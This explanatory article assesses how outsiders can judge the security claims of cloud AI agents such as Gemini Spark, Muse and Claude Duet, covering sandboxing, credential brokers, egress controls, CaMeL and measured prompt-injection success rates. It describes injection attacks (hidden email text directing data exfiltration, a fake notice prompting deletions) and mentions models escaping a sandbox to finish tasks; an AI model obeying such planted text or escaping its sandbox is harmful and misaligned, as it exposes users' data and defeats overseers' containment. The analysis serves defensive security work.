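# Judging the security of a cloud AI agent before outsiders can test it

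## Cloud AI agents and the security claims made for them

A cloud AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks on a computer run by its provider, often with access to the user's accounts. It uses the same kind of model as a chatbot but, as an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News explains, runs in a loop in which the model picks a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. Because the computer is in a data centre, the agent keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Google announced one such agent, Gemini Spark, in May 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, OpenAI released its "dots", and Anthropic previewed Claude Duet in October.

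A cloud AI agent may read a person's email, sign in to their accounts and spend their money, so companies usually publish a description of how they contain it, but often hardly anyone can check that description. Claude Duet opened to a waitlist of paying subscribers in the United States, who are being invited in waves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Anthropic says that it attacked the system itself before then and that an external firm ran a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), The Indian Express reported. People still on the waitlist have those statements and a description of the design, but cannot test them on the agent. What can an outsider know about the agent's security from the description alone?

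### One task, from request to result

Suppose a user tells a cloud AI agent that her electric bill was $389 last month and asks it to find out why by checking the utility's website and the old statements in her email. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* traces this request through the company's own agent, and its description is a reasonable guide to other cloud agents.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes how an agent combines the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, notes from its memory and any material it has fetched into a single prompt. The model makes a plan from that prompt, and the software around it calls the tools that the plan needs.

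Providers put the agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code and tools inside it can reach. Google uses a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor separates the VM from the physical host. Containers are a lighter form of isolation. They keep programs apart but usually share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A serious flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the machine, whereas code that takes over the kernel inside a VM must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Some products use both. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a container inside each user's VM, with the security services outside the container.

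When Google's agent reaches the sign-in page on the utility's website, it hands the live browser to the user, who signs in and hands it back. For accounts that the user connected earlier, such as email, agents usually rely on a credential broker. This service holds passwords and tokens, which are strings of characters accepted in place of passwords, and uses them on the agent's behalf so that the model does not see them. In Claude Duet, a separate service adds the token when a request goes out to a connected app, according to *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic's link with the password manager 1Password does something similar for websites. Anthropic says that Claude can see which login it used but not the password or the one-time code. All these arrangements prevent the agent from leaking a password, because it never has one, but they still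 let it into the account, where it can do most of what a signed-in user can do unless another control stops it.

Strangers write much of what a cloud AI agent reads. Google gives the hypothetical example of a fake promotional email with hidden text that tells the agent to collect details from other messages in the inbox and send them to an outside link. This is a prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction even though the user did not give it. The weakness arises because instructions and untrusted material share a single prompt, and Díaz and colleagues state that current language models do not rigorously separate them. They add that an injected instruction can stay in the agent's memory and affect later, unrelated tasks.

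Google scans incoming material with classifiers (smaller models trained to spot malicious instructions) and adds checks in the main model. No detector catches every attempt, so Google also applies fixed rules, outside the model, on which web addresses the agent may open or send information to. These rules are a form of egress control, which governs what data may leave the sandbox and where it may go. They are needed because a web address can itself contain private data, and opening it sends that data to whoever runs the site.

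In Google's example, the agent next writes scripts to compare hourly electricity use with peak prices, and finds a heat pump that starts at about four in the afternoon. Another set of checks inspects each command before it runs. Commands can be dangerous even without an attacker, because an agent whose last step failed may try something too broad, such as changing files outside its task folder. Finally, the user may ask the agent to move the household to an off-peak plan. Because this would change something in the world, a further check compares the proposed action with the original request and the steps so far, and asks the user to confirm if the consequences are real.

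### Isolation, credentials, egress, authorisation

Most security claims companies make about cloud AI agents fall into four categories, and Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), goes through them almost one by one.

When a provider claims that its agents are isolated, it means that one user's agent cannot reach other users or the provider. Isolation does much less to protect a user from her own agent than from other people's, because her own agent can reach her statements, email and signed-in browser. Google acknowledges that the agent still has to process untrusted content inside the sandbox.

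One claim about credentials is that the model never sees them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes a good argument for this approach. If a credential never enters the sandbox, it cannot leak from there, whether through a careless user, an attacker or the model's own ingenuity. The protection does not depend on the model behaving well. But "never sees" covers several arrangements. Meta stores credentials on the same virtual machine as the agent, in a part that the agent cannot read, so its claim depends on the isolation within that machine as well as on the broker.

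An egress claim is that private data cannot leave unnoticed. Providers support it with fixed rules about destinations, classifiers that check content, or both. Duet has a classifier for outgoing messages and browser uploads, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic admits the classifier may miss sensitive information and flag harmless messages. A fixed rule about destinations has no comparable miss rate, but it can be too coarse. After a failure in one of its own products, Anthropic concluded that permission to contact a domain is in effect permission to use every function available there.

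One authorisation claim is that risky actions need the user's approval. Duet asks before each payment and refuses some actions, such as trading securities, even if the user would approve. The approval card sits outside the model so that nothing the agent reads can answer it, but this does not ensure that the user answers with care. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, approved roughly 93% of permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most requests may well have deserved approval, but Anthropic considers it alongside a decline in attention as requests pile up.

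An agent's security also depends on the permissions its user grants. Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him. The agent accepted an offer and gave out his address, and Robb then learned that the buyer had come to his house late at night. He told the Associated Press, in the story on Boston 25 News, that he traced this to an "always allow" permission he had granted at the start. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him.

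The four properties can fail separately, so strong isolation cannot make up for a weak control elsewhere. If the fake promotional email succeeds, the virtual machine may remain isolated and the password may stay hidden. There may be no approval card either, because reading mail and opening a link both look like routine research. Only the egress control has failed, but the private data has still leaked.

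### What a complete claim contains

A complete security claim specifies a security property, the attacker against whom the property holds, and the configuration in which it holds. If any of these is missing, an outsider cannot tell what observation would prove the claim false.

A common slogan is that an agent "runs in an isolated VM". *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O* (Kurian, 2026) makes this claim for Gemini Spark, stating that every task runs in a "fresh, strictly isolated, ephemeral VM" to help ensure that data never overlaps between sessions. Willison (2026), a software developer, looked for Google's answer to prompt injection and found this the best information available. The claim does describe a security property, separation between sessions, but "help ensure" weakens it enough that a single leak would not strictly contradict it. It also doesn't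 specify the attacker, who might be another customer, whoever wrote a web page that the agent visits, or someone already running code inside the machine. Some of these attackers are much harder to defend against than others.

These claims also omit the configuration, including which parts of the product are in the VM. Anthropic's desktop application is not a cloud agent, but the same point applies. Its VM runs shell commands and code written by the model, while the agent's main loop, the web-fetching tool and the software that communicates with connected services run outside it, according to Anthropic's documentation. "Runs in a VM" would be true of that product but would mislead anyone who thought it covered the whole agent. It also matters who runs the machine. Anthropic provides an isolated VM and limits on network access for Claude Code cloud sessions on its own servers, but customers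 who host the sessions themselves are responsible for isolation, egress and code-repository credentials.

A full statement of the isolation claim might be that an attacker cannot read another user's data, even if they control every page and email the agent reads and can run code of their choice inside the virtual machine. The claim would apply to the consumer version with default settings and all connectors switched on. With these details, a tester would know where to start and what would count as a break.

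A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they must not achieve. Anthropic sorts the dangers to its own products by origin: users who misuse the agent, the model doing harm that nobody asked for, and outsiders who plant text or attack the software. A safeguard can work well against one of these and be useless against another. For example, a check that compares each action with the user's wishes has a fair chance of catching an attack that relies on text hidden in a web page. But Anthropic points out that if a stranger has persuaded the user to paste in the harmful instructions herself, the check has nothing unusual to catch, and only hard limits on files and network traffic remain as defenses.

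### Design, implementation, configuration

Even a complete claim can fail in three places, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

The design may be unsound, so that the system would be insecure even if the engineers built it perfectly. For example, an egress rule might trust a whole domain when only one function there is safe. A careful reader can sometimes find such a flaw without testing the system, if the company has published enough detail.

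A design can also be sound but implemented incorrectly. Suppose the agent may touch only one folder. A file in that folder can be a link to a file somewhere else, so the software has to follow the link before it checks the permission. Anthropic mentions this problem from its own work. If the software checks the permission first, the agent can reach files outside the folder, and the published description would read the same either way.

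Anthropic also reports that the hypervisor and other widely used isolation tools in its containment have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a filter it had written itself. This is one company's experience, but it fits an old rule of thumb in security that widely used tools are safer than custom ones. The components a reader can look up by name have already been attacked for years. Flaws are probably more likely in the newer pieces around them, which are hard to judge from an announcement that may cover them in half a sentence.

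Finally, the running service may not be configured as described. A company can switch a check off for some users, leave an old server in use, or change the product after publishing. Anthropic at first ran the whole agent loop of its desktop product Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, then moved the loop out because any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal, since the code the agent executes stayed inside. Still, an outsider relying on the earlier description would have been wrong about where the agent ran. Sheasha says that his account covers Muse at launch and that Meta will make changes. Willison prefers not to write about products he cannot try, partly because previews have not always matched what companies later released.

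### Kerckhoffs's principle

Companies sometimes hesitate to publish a security design for fear of helping attackers. Cryptographers faced a similar question about ciphers and decided long ago that only the key has to stay secret. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote, as the second of his six rules for military ciphers, that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". People can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design means rebuilding everything that uses it, and a design that many people work with will leak sooner or later.

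Under this principle, a cloud agent's tokens and encryption keys should be secret, and the layout of its sandbox, broker and egress rules should be safe to publish. The principle is harder to apply to classifiers, because an attacker with a copy of the exact classifier can test inputs in private until one gets through. A company therefore has reason to withhold the classifier, but outsiders then cannot tell how much of the protection comes from a sound boundary and how much from attackers not yet knowing what the classifier misses.

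Following the principle does not make a system secure, either. Many published ciphers turned out to be weak, and some attacks on good ones exploit faults in a particular implementation rather than in the mathematics. Publication helps because it lets other people look for the faults. People trust the widely used public ciphers because cryptographers had the full specification, could build working copies, and spent years failing to break them. Someone who reads a company's account of its agent can criticize the design but has no full specification and no copy to attack.

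## What a published architecture can and cannot show

Someone who cannot test an agent can still look for gaps in its published design and work out what would follow if the description were accurate. How much they can learn depends on how much the company has published. Google and Anthropic both announced an agent before most outsiders could use it, but Anthropic gave much more detail.

### Google's announcement of Gemini Spark

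Google presented Spark as a personal agent that would connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other Google apps. The best source on prompt injection that Willison could find was Google's post for Google Cloud's business customers. Besides promising a fresh VM for every task, Google wrote there that all traffic passes through a gateway that enforces data-loss-prevention policies, which means that software scans outgoing material for sensitive data. It also wrote that user credentials remain encrypted and are "never exposed directly to the agent".

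These measures limit the damage a hidden instruction can do, but none of them stops the model from obeying it. The VM keeps one session's data away from another, the gateway may catch private data on its way out, and the encryption protects the passwords. But an injected instruction to delete a folder from the user's Drive could get past all of them, because the deletion doesn't require a password or another session's data, and it sends no private data outside Google.

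The passage also leaves unclear whether the gateway covers private subscribers, because Google introduced it as a protection for "your enterprise". Outsiders could not identify the software either. Google's FAQ said that Spark runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash and "Antigravity", but Google had already given that name to a desktop app, a command-line tool, a developer kit and a code editor. Willison guessed that Spark might use the closed-source program inside the developer kit. He hoped that Google had made Spark "bullet-proof". If not, he saw it as a top candidate for agent security's equivalent of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle was lost after managers had grown used to a known fault.

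Google's defence-in-depth account includes classifiers and action checks against prompt injection, but the passage for business customers leaves them out. Meta's launch of its Muse agent also shows how much depends on which document a person reads. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* counted 39 uses of words such as "attack", "risk" and "prompt injection" in the engineering post and none in the consumer announcement. An omission from an announcement is therefore a good reason to ask the company about it, but weak evidence about the product.

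### Claude Duet, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the opening of Duet's research preview to 21 October 2026 and list no wider release up to 12 November. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised at launch to share more about safety soon, and by 26 October the company had published the details that Pogorelec summarised. Engadget's reporter had not been able to use the agent, and *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* noted that business customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans could not get it yet.

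Duet runs on its own virtual machine and has a dedicated browser for websites that offer no direct connection. It checks the user's connected accounts every few hours without being asked. Anthropic's claims about how it contains this agent become easier to judge once they are rewritten as propositions that a tester could try to refute:

| Published claim | Proposition to test | What a reader can conclude |
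|---|---|---|
| Duet asks before sensitive actions | No payment, deletion or sensitive message goes ahead until the user has approved its real destination and content | Open, because it depends on what counts as sensitive |
| The approval card sits outside the model | Nothing the agent reads or writes can answer the card | Follows from the design, if the description is accurate |
| Some actions are forbidden even with approval | Duet cannot trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter another person's account by any route | Open |
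| A separate check compares each action with the user's intent | Text that takes over the agent cannot get a harmful action past the check | Open |
| Duet never shares card numbers or government identification numbers | These numbers cannot leave in any message or upload, even on request | Anthropic admits that its checks may miss some |
| Duet cannot access passwords, cookies or sign-in tokens | Code running in the agent's workspace cannot read them | Follows for connected apps, if the description is accurate; open for websites |
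| Each agent has its own virtual machine | Code in one user's machine cannot reach another user's data | Open |
| Disconnecting an app stops new access | After disconnection, Duet holds nothing from that app | False, by Anthropic's own account |

The published text completely settles only the last row. Anthropic says that disconnecting an app does not erase what Duet has already stored in its memory, which lasts until the user resets it. This matters because apps that the user previously connected to Claude carry over to Duet automatically. When a person who connected her email for occasional questions in a chat window joins Duet, she also gives email access to an agent that works while she is away.

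The wording of the approval claim changed within days. At launch, Anthropic said Duet was designed to ask before it "sends a message". In Pogorelec's account of the later details, Duet asks before it sends *potentially sensitive* messages. This later version is narrower and makes approval depend on an earlier judgement about what is sensitive. If a sensitive message is misjudged as harmless, the user never gets a card to approve. Perhaps one of the two versions is loosely worded. Anyone with access could check in a few minutes by asking Duet to send some harmless messages, but a person on the waitlist cannot.

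When an approval card does appear, it shows the proposed action, the destination and the content, including the recipients. These details help a user catch a message to a stranger. They help less when the recipient is familiar and the harmful text is deep in a long attachment. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" and expects to keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval.

The firmest promise in the list appears to be that the agent will not take forbidden actions, such as transferring money. This may well be easy to enforce in a connected app, because Anthropic can leave out the function that moves the money. It is harder in a browser, where making a transfer takes a few clicks and some typing, much like filling in any other form, so software has to detect the transfer before it can block it. A tester would want to try unfamiliar banks, foreign languages and payment pages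 with unusual layouts.

The Indian Express identifies the separate check on actions that need no user approval as Anthropic's "auto mode" classifier, which the company also uses in Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a second model that reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Claude Code approves some actions without sending them to the classifier. If Duet works the same way, the check does not cover "each action", though the two products may well differ here.

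Putting the check outside the working model is a sound choice because an attacker who takes over the agent does not automatically control the check. But the check is also a model and can misjudge, and the design alone does not show how often this happens. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which is about the older Claude Opus 4.5, calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem". Duet runs on the newer Opus 5.5, which may resist it better.

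The model has instructions never to share card numbers or government identification numbers, and the classifier screens outgoing messages for them. The instructions help prevent honest mistakes, but a prompt injection works by getting a model to depart from its instructions, so protection against an attacker depends mostly on the classifier and the approval card. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. The rule for health and financial details is less strict. Duet needs explicit consent, but the user's instruction to send the information can count as consent. This is hard to avoid in a useful product, since users don't want to confirm twice that the clinic should get the medical form. However, software then has to decide what an instruction covers, for example whether permission to send the form to one clinic also covers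 a second address that appeared in the clinic's reply.

Everything in this list may also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026), an older help page, says that features at this stage are more likely than others to change significantly before general release, and that some never reach general release.

### Refuting a design and confirming one

Most of the propositions in the table are claims that something can never happen. A reader can refute such a claim by finding one route that the described controls do not cover. Confirming it is much harder, because the reader would have to know every route and be sure that the engineers wrote each control correctly and that the running service has them all switched on. No description of ordinary length contains all this information, and writing more would not ensure that the controls are correct or switched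 on.

Finding an uncovered route is still useful. Anthropic's security team reviews proposals for AI agents on paper before it allows them, and Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes the questions the team asks. The team first asks what untrusted content the agent takes in, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. If the answer is "nothing", Anthropic considers the risk specific to agents to be near zero and advises moving quickly. The team then asks what the agent can do, and on whose behalf. Duet takes in email and the open web, and it can send, buy and delete in the user's name, so by Anthropic's test it needs close examination.

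A review can also find that nobody has said who the attacker is, as with Spark. Anthropic does better with Duet, mentioning instructions hidden in web pages and fake versions of its password form. The design can only partly remove the danger of fake forms. Anthropic tells users that genuine requests appear only during a sign-in they started themselves, so the defence depends on the user remembering this. Security can also fail without an attacker, since Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. A team that tests Duet's virtual machine only against malicious web pages would miss that possibility.

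The most useful thing a review can find is a dangerous combination of ordinary features. If an agent can read private data, takes in text written by strangers, and can send data out, a stranger can write text that instructs it to fetch the data and send it to them. People in the field call this combination the "lethal trifecta", though each feature is fairly harmless alone. It is easy to spot from a feature list, and removing any one of the three features blocks this attack.

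*Gemini Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, applied this test to Google's agent, including Spark's scheduled tasks. Adversa AI worked from Google's documentation, published vulnerabilities and other people's research. It found all three conditions in the default configuration: the remote browser loads pages from any site, connected apps give the agent access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and the agent can send email and visit web addresses. It also interpreted Google's documentation to mean that Spark can run a user's personal scheduled tasks without approval for each action, with a review only when other people are involved.

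The same profile also shows the limits of judging security by reading. Adversa AI gave Google's screening of incoming text two points out of three, commenting that Google had documented it but nobody had published an independent adversarial test. The score therefore reflects the quality of the evidence as well as the quality of the screening, and a perfect filter with no published test could have received the same mark. Adversa AI also describes the browser's outbound access inconsistently, as "unrestricted" in one place and "filtered but bypassable" in another, while Google told its business customers that all of Spark's traffic goes through a scanning gateway. To resolve this, someone has to send marked test data from a running agent and check whether it arrives. Adversa AI's numerical scores also deserve some caution, because part of the penalty comes from a since-patched flaw in the Chrome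 browser's Gemini panel, which is weak evidence about the security of a VM in Google's data centre.

Duet has the same three features and could hardly do its job without them. It has to read the user's email, which is private and full of text from strangers, and it has to be able to reply. Anthropic has therefore put its controls on the third feature, the ability to send data out, using approval cards and a classifier that checks outgoing content. If a hidden instruction gets past the model, whether data leaks depends mostly on that classifier, which Anthropic admits is imperfect, and on a user who may be tired of approval cards. A reader can infer this from the design without running any tests, but can't use the design to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

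This kind of review reveals almost no coding errors. Claude Code, for example, asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in which the program processed settings from the folder before the user had answered. In one case, those settings could cause a command to run at startup. Anthropic fixed the problem by delaying the processing until after the user's decision. A published design would have correctly mentioned the trust prompt, but the fault was in the order of the two steps. Few companies would think to describe that order, and even fewer readers would question it.

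### What follows when the agent never holds a secret

Some security claims follow from a design, provided the description is accurate. For example, Anthropic argues that a credential cannot leak from a sandbox it never enters. A reader can accept this without attack statistics, and it will still hold when attackers and models improve. The argument covers the tokens for Duet's connected apps. Similarly, a virtual card keeps the user's real payment details out of the purchase, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

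Website passwords are harder to protect. The user types her password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to the cloud browser, and the browser enters it on the site. This keeps the password out of the model's prompt, but the password and the cookies that keep the user signed in still reach a browser that the agent operates. Anthropic's claim that Duet cannot read them therefore depends on how well Anthropic has separated the inside of the browser from the agent's tools. That separation may be excellent, but a bug in it could expose the password or cookies, whereas a bug in the workspace cannot leak a token that was never there.

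Hiding a secret also does little to limit its use. The service that adds tokens to Duet's requests will add one to a request caused by a hidden instruction, unless something else stops it, because that request comes from the same agent as the legitimate ones. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority gets it to act for them. *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?*, a Travis Media blog post about the link between Claude and the password manager, reaches the same conclusion about websites. Access to email makes this worse, because an inbox also receives password reset links for many other sites.

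Isolation has the same limit, as Anthropic acknowledges on its help page for Claude Cowork. A company can reduce the exposure by narrowing the agent's access, for instance with a token that allows reading email but not sending it. This provides another structural guarantee, but it also means the agent cannot reply to messages.

### CaMeL, a design with a formal guarantee

Duet relies on models to judge whether an action is safe. CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is meant to defend against prompt injection without relying on that judgement. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

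CaMeL's design depends on the distinction between a program's control flow and its data flow. Control flow is the sequence of steps the program takes and the conditions for taking them. Data flow is the movement of values between steps. An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading everything it has fetched so far, so a sentence in an email can change both. CaMeL fixes the control flow before the agent reads anything untrusted.

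In one example from the paper, a user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit.

A "privileged" model receives the user's request and a list of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that finds the notes, extracts an email address and a file name, fetches that file, and sends it to that address. The model writes this program without access to the address or the file name, just as a person can write "add A and B" without knowing either number.

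Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the notes to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value in the requested format. If someone has added a line to the notes telling the agent to delete all its files, the quarantined model may treat it as a real instruction, but it cannot delete the files. The program has no deletion step, and editing the notes cannot add one.

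This much comes from Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. An attacker can still put a false address in the notes, and the program will then run exactly as written but send the document to the wrong person. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter carries them along whenever it computes one value from another. Before each tool runs, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. A policy for email might allow a document to go only to people who already have permission to read it, or to an address that the user typed herself. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the system stops or asks the user.

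The architecture guarantees that untrusted data cannot make the agent take a step outside the program written from the user's request, and that no tool receives a value its policy forbids. This holds for any text in the notes, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, even if every attack succeeds against the quarantined model. A classifier cannot give this kind of guarantee, however low its error rate in tests.

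CaMeL's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The user's request has to be trustworthy, so CaMeL does not protect a user if a stranger persuades them to paste in harmful instructions. Someone also has to write correct policies. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for permission, and users may start approving without looking. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of its reports, so an attacker who wrote an email can still make the agent's summary of it false. Some information can also escape through side channels, which are indirect signs such as how many times a program repeated a visible step. CaMeL has a stricter mode that closes some of these channels by treating everything inside a conditional step as dependent on the condition.

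The argument also assumes that the interpreter has been written correctly. The researchers released their code as a research artefact and warned that it probably contains bugs and might not be fully secure. If a company announced a product built on CaMeL, its design would be much easier to trust, but outsiders would still need tests or attestation (cryptographic evidence of the software a remote machine is running) to know what the service does.

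Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. The agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. (The first version of the paper, a few months earlier, reported 67% with CaMeL.) Completing about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended agent seems a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee. The agent with CaMeL also used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge.

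However, CaMeL does worse than its average on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds, such as a request to carry out whatever a certain email asks for. The privileged model cannot plan these steps because it never reads the email. Duet is meant largely for this kind of task, since it looks through an inbox and works out what needs doing. A CaMeL-style agent could safely summarise the morning's email for the user, but it would have to give up much of the initiative that Anthropic is selling or ask the user to authorise each new plan.

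Later researchers have mostly tried to recover some of this flexibility or strengthen the assumptions. Tallam and Miller objected in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that a business cannot assume every initial request is trustworthy, and proposed screening requests as well. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft used similar labels in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), but let the model continue planning step by step, hiding untrusted content from it where necessary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, however, argued in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommended building narrower agents whose limits can be enforced.

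*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), by Foerster and colleagues, is the extension of CaMeL closest to a cloud agent with its own browser. An agent that operates a screen normally has to look at it before every click, but CaMeL forbids the planner to look at anything untrusted. Foerster and colleagues observed that most tasks on a screen follow predictable paths, so their planner writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and so lost much more than on AgentDojo. It also has a new weakness, which they call branch steering. An attacker who controls what appears on the screen cannot add a step to the plan, but can sometimes make the agent take the wrong branch, and the plan allows every step on that branch.

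## What measured attack rates show

Companies estimate how often prompt injections would succeed by attacking their own agents. They publish an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a particular test that achieve the attacker's goal.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers early access to Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude click and type in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. New safeguards, including revised standing instructions and a block on some categories of website, reduced the rate to 11.2%. On a smaller "challenge" set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as text in parts of a page that people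 do not normally see, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

These comparisons are good evidence that the safeguards stop many of the attacks in the test. The 11.2% itself is harder to use because it depends on which cases Anthropic included. The same agent would have scored worse if the test had included more easy attacks. The zero is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic had aimed some of its safeguards at browser-specific attacks and the set contained only four types. Anthropic also ran every test in an "autonomous mode" that asks for fewer confirmations, so users who kept the confirmations on may have been better protected. It does not say how often it ran each case, but it presumably ran at least some of them more than once, since no whole number of cases out of 123 comes to 11.2%.

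Three months later Anthropic published results against a stronger attacker, a program that it says tries and combines techniques already known to work. The program had 100 attempts in each test environment. The safeguards from the original launch did little against it, lowering the success rate with Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 10.7%. The safeguards in the August test had halved the success rate, though that test may have used a different model. Newer safeguards lowered the rate to 2.0%, and to 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5. The measured effectiveness of a safeguard therefore depends heavily on the attacks used to test it.

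### Attack rates in a 2026 system card

Developers now publish most of these figures in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. In July 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of the model that runs Duet. It contains three tests in which the attacker could try each scenario many times. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

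| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | Shade | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | Professional red-teamers, in a test that Anthropic built | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |

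Measured attack rates depend on how many tries the attacker gets. When Opus 5 wrote code without safeguards, about one attempt in 180 succeeded, but an attacker who tried 200 times succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios.

Anthropic calls these attackers adaptive, which normally means that they design attacks against the particular defence under test and revise them after each failure. The coding test only partly fits this description, because Anthropic trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, and then used it on Opus 5. Anthropic says the browser test's environments "contain" the red-teamers' attacks, which suggests that the red-teamers wrote at least some of them beforehand. A person who tried to break Opus 5 and its safeguards together might do better than the attackers in either test.

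The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the zero in the last row as a major result, because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The safeguards seem to account for most of the result. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tested in the same way, let through 29.7% of attempts without them and none with them. These safeguards are Claude's "auto mode", which combines software that flags incoming malicious content with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Duet reportedly uses the same classifier, so the result is relevant to it. But Anthropic ran the test inside Claude Cowork, its desktop product, and Duet may be configured differently.

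Results from one setting can also be a poor guide to another. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two percentages match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and the July card had 14 screen scenarios. If the February test also had 14, a different outcome in one scenario would have changed the result by about seven percentage points.

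Anthropic's card also compares models from different developers, using attacks that Gray Swan collected in a public competition in early 2026. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because competitors had attacked that model when they wrote their entries. Opus 5's lead calls for some caution too, because the model came out after the competition and no competitor could have written an attack for it.

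### Repeated attempts

To compare such figures, a reader needs to know how a success rate changes with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

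1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 1%, ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance and a hundred give about 63%.

The number of attempts allowed helps explain why some published figures seem to conflict. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection through outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a similar figure for a newer OpenAI model. In Anthropic's card, attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on the first attempt, which is close to OpenAI's own result, and 20.0% of the time when allowed 15 attempts.

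Measured rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which 4.7% of single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An average rate of 1% could mean that attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. A hundred attempts would then break about 87% of the first half and none of the second, or roughly 43% overall instead of 63%. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, putting their average rate into the formula gives too high an overall figure. Users whose own situation is easy to attack still face a higher risk than the overall figure.

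### Zero successes

A test in which every attack failed does not show that the true rate is zero. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the question is how high *p* could be without making that result very surprising. The usual threshold is a 5% chance, so the upper bound is the value of *p* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

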